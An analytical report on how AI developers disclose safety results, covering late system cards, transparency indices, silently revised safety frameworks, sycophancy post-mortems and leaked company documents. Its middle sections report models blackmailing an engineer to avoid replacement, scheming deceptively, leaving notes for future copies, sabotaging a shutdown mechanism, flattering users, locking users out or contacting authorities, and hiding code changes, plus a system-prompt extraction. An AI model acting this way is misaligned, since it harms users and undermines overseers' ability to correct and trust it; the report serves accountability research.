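OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card appeared, and at first offered it only to software developers. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a company spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 would have no separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. It released those two models later the same week and published a safety report for them.

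The wording of the White House commitments gives OpenAI's reason some support, because they covered only models more powerful than the current frontier, and GPT-4.1 was probably not one. If it was not, OpenAI kept to the commitments, although it departed from its usual practice.

The exemption is still a poor guide to which models need a safety report. OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* put the improvement at 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks. OpenAI's own safety evaluation had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though not enough to block its release. Kahn and Nolan observed that, without a report on GPT-4.1, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had crossed the thresholds that GPT-4o stayed below.

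SplxAI, a security vendor, soon put GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through more than 1,000 simulated cases with the same instructions. It found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI had advised developers to write more explicit instructions for the new model, but this advice did not solve the problem in SplxAI's tests. SplxAI has a commercial reason to find weaknesses, and its tests covered one kind of application. Even so, a customer replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would have wanted this comparison, which a system card could have supplied.

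In May, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It again defended releasing the model without a system card, saying that it "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model", according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. That is a sensible reason to expect few new kinds of risk, but it doesn't address the much larger number of people exposed to the existing ones once the model moved from a developers' service to a consumer product.

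OpenAI had also published the card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after releasing the product, and experts criticised Meta's card for Llama 4 as too short. GPT-4.1 differs from the other cases because OpenAI explained why it would not publish a card, so readers at least knew not to wait for one.

### What a late card can and cannot do

People keep using a model for months after its release, so a late card still helps those who have yet to adopt it. Outside experts can check the tests for mistakes, and researchers can use the results as a baseline for the next model. But a late card can't help users decide whether to use the model in the first three weeks. Gemini's fuller report was missing for about three of the eight months between the model's release and the publication of a card for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that card to 18 November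 2025.

When a developer publishes a system card on release day, the card also proves that the tests it describes were finished before the release. When the card comes out three weeks later, readers have to trust the dates it gives for each test, if it gives any. Google may well have tested first, as it claimed, but it gave up the simplest way to prove this by publishing late.

The delay also gives the developer more room to choose which results to publish, because by then it has seen what outside testers found and what critics asked about. Google's April card came after public complaints, as a reactive disclosure would, but nobody outside Google could check it against the company's unpublished test results.

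Developers can reasonably reply that a preview is a form of testing, and that a strict deadline would produce less detailed cards or slower releases. A later report can also include evidence from real use. But a company can still publish the results behind its decision to release a model on release day, and add to them later. Users might also want to know if there are too few results to fill a card.

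A late system card should get nearly as much weight as one published on time for what it reports about the test results, but much less as evidence that the developer tests before release or will give users bad news in time for them to act on it.

### How well companies keep such promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with all eight White House commitments. They broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point only if its own published material showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

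The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7% and Apple came last with 13.3%. The numbers are less precise than they look. For example, the average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) is 17% in the paper's summary but 22.9% in its results.

The companies averaged 64% on public reporting, the commitment at issue in the two cases. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score for capabilities to market forces, which fits the theory of voluntary disclosure. Google met six of the seven indicators for public reporting, missing only the one for reporting adversarial tests. Bankston found much the same gap in the Gemini card a few months later.

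The scores use information up to 31 December 2024, so they do not cover the Gemini or GPT-4.1 episodes. They also do not account for lateness, because the indicators measure only whether a company reported something. A company that publishes every card three weeks late could get full marks. A low score may mean only that a company did the work without publishing proof, which most of the commitments did not require.

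*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a later period and more aspects of transparency. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model's use. One indicator requires a company to evaluate a model's risks before release and disclose the results "concurrent with release", a deadline that the White House text lacks.

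The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies. Most companies scored in both years lost points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

Part of the difference comes from who wrote the reports. The researchers asked every company to submit its own, and seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They compiled the information themselves for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. A company that writes its own report can disclose new facts to earn a point, while researchers can only collect what is already public. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, wrote their own reports, while the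 three lowest, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, did not. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

A low score for a company that submitted no report therefore partly reflects its unwillingness to take part. That does not explain the lower scores of Meta and OpenAI, which wrote their own reports in 2025 and still lost many points. There is fairly good evidence that transparency declined, though probably by less than the headline drop of 17 points suggests.

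### Promises that change without notice

Readers often judge a system card against the developer's safety framework, so a card that would have broken the developer's commitments can meet them after the framework changes. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework the same week it launched GPT-4.1. Kahn and Nolan reported that the new version no longer included persuasion among the risks to assess before release, and that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some experts praised OpenAI for being open about its process, and others found the changes alarming.

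*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measures what share of such changes developers announce. It compares successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, tracing 710 individual commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or what must follow. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

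Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The account did not mention 118 of these at all. For another 134 it identified the commitment or the general kind of commitment affected, but not what had happened to it. The share of silent changes depends on how the second group counts:

strict share = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient share = 118 / 392 = 30%

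xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. They contained 88 material changes, and counting those as silent would raise the strict share to about 71%. The figures also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit, and including those would lower the share. The table lists six of the twelve revisions.

| Framework revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
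|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | No account | No account |

Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, developers made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

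OpenAI had committed to continue enabling external research and government access. The new version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it dropped the twofold speed-up figure from its example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up text for two of its revisions, including the largest. It also did not mention, in its account of the largest revision, removing a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

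These figures depend heavily on judgement. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The models and Zhu often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, so the lenient figure is the safer of the two. The figures also depend on the unit of counting. If a whole section of a framework counts as one change, the strict share falls to 49% and the lenient share to 20%. Zhu does not claim that anybody meant to hide anything, since the people who write an announcement may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

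The motive matters little to a reader who wants to hold a developer to its word. An outsider who has only the current framework will judge a new card by the weaker promise, without knowing there was once a stronger one.

### Practice up to late 2026

Developers continued to revise their frameworks without fully accounting for the changes after 2025. On Zhu's strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions completed before January 2026, when a California law began to require a published justification for such changes. In the five revisions completed after that, 67% were silent. The sample is too small to show that disclosure got worse, but there is no sign that it improved.

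Google DeepMind now keeps a public list of its model cards with a date for each, including 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 May 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are the dates of the latest updates, so each card first appeared on that day or earlier. The list is a real improvement on the spring of 2025, when outsiders had to ask whether a card existed. But it does not give each card's first publication date next to the model's release date, and readers would need both to catch another delay like the one in 2025.

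It remains unconfirmed whether the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all had system cards on release day. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish long cards, including those for GPT-5 and Mythos 5, but the existence of a card does not show when it was published. The Transparency Index comes closest to tracking this, with an indicator for risk results disclosed at release, but its 2025 edition predates the current models.

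## A system card that volunteered bad results and a post-mortem that followed complaints

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an unflattering account of one of their own models in spring 2025. OpenAI's account was reactive, coming in two posts a few days after users began to complain about an update that made ChatGPT flatter them. The posts explained why OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with a system card that described the model attempting blackmail in a safety test. As far as is known, nobody else was about to reveal that result, so this disclosure was proactive.

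### What Anthropic volunteered

Anthropic's safety policy already required tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. For Claude Opus 4, the company added its first detailed assessment of whether a model would act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes one group of tests in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

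The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, so the 84% can't be read as a rate for ordinary use. When the model had other options, it preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic added that earlier models also attempted blackmail, though less often, but its account of the test doesn't include their rates or the number of runs.

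Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo tested an early version and found that it used strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. The model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, and tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo still advised against deploying that version, even inside the company.

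Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's findings to the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which Anthropic later reduced. It admitted that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and it based its belief that the released model behaved about as well as its other models on its own similar tests. Apollo's warning is therefore independent evidence only about a version that customers never got, and readers have to take Anthropic's word about the released model.

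### Was candour punished?

Many headlines left out the conditions of the test. PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline without mentioning how few choices the model had, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) led with the same test.

Another passage in the card angered software developers more. Anthropic had warned that the model might lock users out of a system, or email the press and the police, if it found serious wrongdoing, had access to a command line and had instructions to take initiative. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, summarised this on X without mentioning the instructions. In replies collected by VentureBeat, one startup founder wrote that he would never give the model access to his computer, and another commenter said that it made him root a bit more for OpenAI. Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it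 out of context. Some of the anger was about his careless summary, since the card did mention the instructions, but Anthropic could have avoided the anger by not publishing the result.

Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, praised Anthropic's openness and thought the backlash would probably make other companies less forthcoming. A study Anthropic published a month later strengthens this worry. The company tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, and Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported how widespread blackmail was among them. Competitors' models had much the same weakness, but only Anthropic had been criticised, because it had published first.

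The opposing argument is that the card was good for Anthropic's image. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic had released its models with a full safety report, while some competitors' cards were late or missing. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and one of its product leads told Goldman that sharing its safety standards puts pressure on other labs to improve. Reporting alarming results fits that image, and the result that a model plotted against its replacement also makes the model look clever.

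In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, went further and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that favoured it. In April 2026 he called the 16-model study irresponsible. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he claimed that the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get blackmail, and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

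Sacks is right that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic had said so about its own test from the start. It is less clear whether the model was just playing along. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the study's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it reasoned that the situation was real. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction tend to, which would make Sacks partly right. Either way, a customer would want to know about the behavior, because a model acting out a story can still do harm when it is connected to somebody's real email.

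The image argument is much weaker for two other admissions in the card. Anthropic had mistakenly omitted from the model's training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a customer gives a model). It had also let about 150,000 published transcripts from its research on deceptive AI into the training data, and an early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of the deceptive AI they depicted. These mistakes make the company look careless without making the model look capable, so they are clearer disclosures against interest than the blackmail result, which got the headlines.

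The card probably lost Anthropic some customers and impressed others. Publishing bad results hurts a company known for caution less than it would hurt its competitors, so Anthropic deserves somewhat less credit for candour than the backlash alone would suggest.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the flattering update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released several updates to its personality, and the one in April 2025 caused problems within days.

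| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Users send OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, puzzling emails about how deeply ChatGPT understands them |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the update, and users complain right away about excessive flattery |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and changes the model's system prompt that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
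| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first post |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second post |

In its April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, but it did not mention how it had tested the update or why it had released it. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin" and noted that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. Altman had also promised, in a message that Wccftech quoted, to share what the company learned. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about the flattery, but it could have published nothing more about it after this post.

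Instead it published a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now called "the wrong call". It also said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

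The May post was still reactive, since the complaints had prompted it. But outsiders had not yet exposed the testers' doubts, so OpenAI deserves more credit for disclosing those than for admitting that the model flattered people. Willison thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers, which the April post had not mentioned.

The May post may also have understated the testers' warning. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. They heard that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release. Both accounts could be true if nobody used the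 word in a formal test report. But if the employees are right, OpenAI made a fairly specific warning sound vague.

OpenAI also told users that it had restored a version with more balanced behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was sycophantic too, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had acknowledged this on X when he referred to "the last couple of" updates. Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentioned it, or the emails Altman had received in March. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. An update that lasted about four days cannot explain all of those cases, but anyone who read the two posts in May could reasonably have thought the problem was over.

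### Who knew, and who could check

Anthropic knew about the blackmail before release and told customers on release day. OpenAI knew before release that some of its testers were uneasy about the update, but it didn't tell the public until a week after the update had reached everyone. It may not have known how serious the problem was, because it had no test to measure it. OpenAI had noticed a warning and given it too little weight, so this was only partly a failure of detection, and at first it was not a decision to hide something.

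Outsiders found the flattery almost immediately by using ChatGPT. The blackmail would have taken longer to find, because somebody had to construct a suitable scenario, but it probably would have come out eventually. Goldman noted that in the same week the Claude card appeared, Palisade Research, an independent firm, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. No user of the released products could have discovered Anthropic's missing dataset, Apollo's advice or the doubts of OpenAI's testers.

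Anyone with access to Claude Opus 4 can try a similar blackmail scenario, although they may not get exactly the same 84% rate. They cannot repeat Apollo's tests, because Anthropic never released the version Apollo used. OpenAI's users already had their own conversations as evidence of the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt from before and after the rollback. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the older prompt included an instruction to match the user's tone, and the newer one included an instruction to avoid flattery. That fits OpenAI's statement that it had changed the prompt.

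The decisions inside OpenAI were harder to check. Reporters with dozens of sources took about six months to do it, and they found gaps in an account that had seemed candid. Interviews with 40 Anthropic employees might also reveal gaps in Anthropic's system card, so the lack of a known contradiction does not show that the card was complete.

### Learning from a failure and predicting the next report

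OpenAI's May post is the better guide to how a process can fail. The company already knew what had gone wrong, so it could work backwards to identify the training signal that contributed, the tests that missed the problem, the people who objected and the reason managers overruled them. Another developer could act on this the same week, for example by not letting user ratings outweigh its testers' judgement.

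Anthropic's card was much less informative about why the model resorted to blackmail. A year later, Kutasov and colleagues attributed the behaviour to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with few examples of how to behave when the model could use tools such as email. They also described the blackmail test as representative of "a much broader failure in Claude's alignment". In 2025 Anthropic had judged that the behaviour did not seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts and that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk. Readers would have been about right to believe the bad result in the card but discount the company's mild interpretation of it.

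The card is better evidence of what its developer will report next time than OpenAI's posts are. Anthropic had never published an alignment assessment before, so a secretive company in its position could have left out the whole assessment and few readers would have noticed. OpenAI did more than it had to in May, but it disclosed its testers' doubts only because the update had failed in public. Readers could not tell whether testers had raised similar doubts about updates that drew fewer complaints, such as the one in March.

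### What the companies reported afterwards

In the May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its next default model, GPT-5, was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. But the commercial pressure behind the April decision persisted. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

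Anthropic changed its safety training and kept publishing the results. In 2026 it reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail completely in the 16-model study's test, compared with a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. That result is favourable to the company, so it needs more scrutiny than the original admission did. Kutasov and colleagues supplied some of that scrutiny themselves by disclosing that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like those in the test. In their experiments, this kind of training lowered the blackmail rate without reducing misbehaviour on a broader assessment. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A good result on the blackmail test therefore shows little about how Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 behave elsewhere.

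Later Claude cards continued to report on the blackmail tests, according to a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's research blog. The same post described new failures, including agents that altered records and hid a change to code. In September 2025, Anthropic also corrected some results from a coding test in the Claude Opus 4 card and noted the change at the front, four weeks after it published the right numbers in the Opus 4.1 card.

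OpenAI also kept publishing unwelcome results, though not always in system cards. After releasing GPT-5, it estimated in a blog post that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its later cards have reported cases of misbehaviour that it had been collecting, but they may not all include a sycophancy score that readers could compare over time. OpenAI's promise to communicate more proactively covered updates to ChatGPT, not incidents such as the German wiki episode of 2026.

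## Leaked documents and what companies published afterwards

When a developer's internal or unreleased document leaks, outsiders can compare it with what the developer publishes on the same matter. Leaks between 2024 and 2026 exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, Meta's rules for its chatbots, and a draft announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. OpenAI apologised and changed its terms. Meta deleted some of the passages reporters had asked about. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages twelve days after the leak.

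### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Willison (2024) quoted the main terms. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

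Altman replied on X the next day. In his statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he confirmed that earlier exit documents had included a provision for cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a leaked message to staff, covered in Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

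On Kwon's own account, OpenAI knew about the problem by April 2024 at the latest. The company may have been preparing a correction when Vox published, but no evidence of this has emerged.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made the claims of ignorance harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. The papers included broad powers to take equity back. Kwon had signed a termination letter under which the recipient had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents to suggest that Altman did know.

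Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, because executives sign long documents they haven't read, and having the power to take equity back is different from threatening to use it. Kwon's letter is harder to explain, since it stated the condition in one plain sentence. The leak had already established that the provision existed, so readers can accept Altman's admission of that, but his claim that he didn't know about it remains unproven.

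Later that month OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, released former employees from it except where the promise was mutual, and told them it would not cancel their vested equity. These changes were more useful to outsiders than the apology because they allowed people who knew the company to contradict it. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left without signing the exit agreement, said that documents from when he joined still restricted what he could say, Neowin reported.

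### What a ban on criticism does to other disclosures

If a system card leaves out a bad result, someone who worked on the model probably knows, and might say so after leaving. Readers therefore have some reason to trust a card that no former employee has disputed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a favourable safety claim has a 20% chance of being false. Former employees publicly contradict half of all false claims and never contradict a true one. If nobody contradicts the claim, the chance that it is false falls to

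0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

Now suppose that an exit agreement cuts the share of false claims that former employees contradict from 50% to 5%. The chance that an undisputed claim is false is then

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) = 19%

Under the agreement, readers can infer almost nothing from former staff's silence about any system card, red-team report or incident report the company publishes, even an accurate one. Such a rule hurts an honest developer because it makes the developer's true claims harder to tell from false ones.

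The secrecy of OpenAI's agreement made the problem worse. Until May 2024 most readers did not know to allow for the agreement, so they would have estimated about 11% when the correct figure was 19%.

Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken anybody's equity tells us little, since a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if everyone complies. The agreement also gave OpenAI less reason to disclose, because an employer that can silence its former staff risks less by waiting.

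Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential, such as customer data, model weights and unpatched vulnerabilities. But a confidentiality duty limited to these would still let a former employee say that a published safety report was misleading. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures whatever the contract says, but an employee with millions of dollars at stake might not want to test that in court.

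Vox cited unnamed former employees, so the ban did not silence everyone, but it probably reduced how many spoke and how openly. Former employees were also among the sources for the reporters who later found gaps in OpenAI's account of the update that made its model flatter users. Those sources would have had more to lose under the old terms.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the Reuters article, which Global News carried, the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black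 people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions earlier in the month. The removal was therefore reactive, even though it came before the article.

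According to Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, the company also said that including the passage had been an error. Whoever drafted it may have made a mistake, but that doesn't explain why so many reviewers approved it. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* noted that the document had a section on users who describe themselves as children, so the subject was hard to miss. The approval records might show whether the reviewers overlooked the passage or accepted it.

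In his letter of 15 August, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records and produce documents so that Congress could investigate. He also objected that Meta had retracted the rules only after they came to light. Senator Ed Markey also wrote to Meta, again urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. Neither letter by itself compelled Meta to disclose anything, but Congress can issue a subpoena if the answers are poor.

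Meta said publicly that children could not use its platforms, but Markey pointed out that its internal rules repeatedly gave hypothetical examples involving children. The child in one example was eight, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025), while Meta's minimum age was 13. Meta could have meant the ban and still written rules about children, because some children lie about their age and a careful company would plan for that. But if Meta expected eight-year-olds to get past its ban, it should have told its staff to protect them, and these rules permitted the opposite.

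The leaked rules are strong evidence of what Meta told its staff to accept but weak evidence of how its chatbots usually behaved, since eWeek reported that the permitted answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Finding out how often children received such answers would require the chat logs or a large test.

The rules can still help readers interpret other safety claims. Willison (2025) considered documents like this one among the best available on how a company expects its systems to behave. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot followed the company's child-safety policy in 99% of tests. If the policy permits romantic conversations with children, the figure could be accurate and still not reassure parents. System cards often give such scores without the full rules behind them.

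Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. The self-harm restriction went further than the deletions Meta had announced in August, so it is better evidence that the company had reconsidered its approach, although senators were already asking questions by then.

### The Claude Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026 Fortune told Anthropic that a draft blog post about an unreleased model was in a data store that anyone could search. Two security researchers had found it separately, and one counted close to 3,000 unpublished files there. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic closed off the store, blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing software, and confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet.

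In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity and warned of coming models that could exploit weaknesses faster than defenders could fix them. It planned to start with a small group of early users and to give organisations that defend software a head start. Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also published a technical account of the model's hacking abilities, a system card, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risk that the model might act against its developer's wishes.

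The system card contained much that nobody had reported from the leak. Anthropic disclosed that its models had, on rare occasions, done things they clearly should not have, and even more rarely had seemed to hide them. It also disclosed that, late in testing, it had found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Admitting those mistakes is a clearer disclosure against interest than warning about hacking.

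### After the leak, or because of it?

A leak caused a later disclosure if, without the leak, the company would have published nothing, or would have published less or later. The leak caused Anthropic's statement on 26 March, since the company was answering a reporter's questions. The system card also came after the leak, but there is much less reason to think the leak caused it.

Anthropic did not state in its account of the release decision that it had planned the card before 26 March. There is a fair amount of indirect evidence that it had:

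- The leaked draft already had headings and a publication date, which suggested to Nolan that it was part of a planned launch. In it, Anthropic promised to share what it learned about cybersecurity risks with defenders.
- iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an account by an independent developer, reports that Anthropic created and last edited the draft on 13 March, 13 days before the leak. The developer took that date from the publishing system's own records, though Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed it.
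- Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. The card covers trials with biologists and tests by outside groups, which would have been very hard to arrange, run and write up in twelve days.
- Anthropic's stated practice was to publish a card with each major release. Its safety policy also required a public discussion of risk whenever it released a significantly more capable model.

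However, Mythos was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available, so Anthropic's practice with earlier releases is an imperfect guide. The company could have complied with its policy by publishing a much shorter document, but by April the public knew that the model existed and might be dangerous, so a short document would have looked evasive.

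Even before the leak, therefore, Anthropic very probably planned to publish a safety assessment, and probably a full system card. The leak may have affected the document's length or publication date. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic told the newsletter, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, that it had briefed senior US officials before the launch. This does not settle what Anthropic planned before the leak, because the briefings are undated and could have come after it.

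The card should count as proactive disclosure of matters nobody had exposed, such as the testing mistakes, and as reactive disclosure of the model's existence and its general danger to cybersecurity. Regulation may also have required some of these disclosures, since Anthropic included tests under a framework it uses for regulatory compliance.

### How to compare a leaked document with a published one

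People tend to trust leaked documents because nobody wrote them to persuade the public. That is a good reason to trust OpenAI's exit papers and Meta's chatbot rules. Employees had to sign the exit papers, and Meta's staff had to apply the rules, so the documents were part of the companies' conduct, not just a description of it.

The Mythos draft was different, because Anthropic wrote it to announce a product. The leak did not make the draft's claims about the model's power more reliable. In April Altman, whose company is a competitor, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Fortune (2026). But the same article reports that Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which is much better evidence of hacking ability than the leak is.

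Leaked documents have weaknesses of their own, and the three cases differ in which ones matter most.

| Leaked document | Intended readers | How it got out | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers | Departing staff | Vox obtained them and also cited former employees | Sources may have had a grievance and money at stake |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Staff and contractors | Reuters obtained a copy | The public saw only extracts, and the rules do not show how often chatbots gave such answers |
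| Anthropic's Mythos draft | The public | Researchers found it in an open data store | It was an unfinished advertisement |

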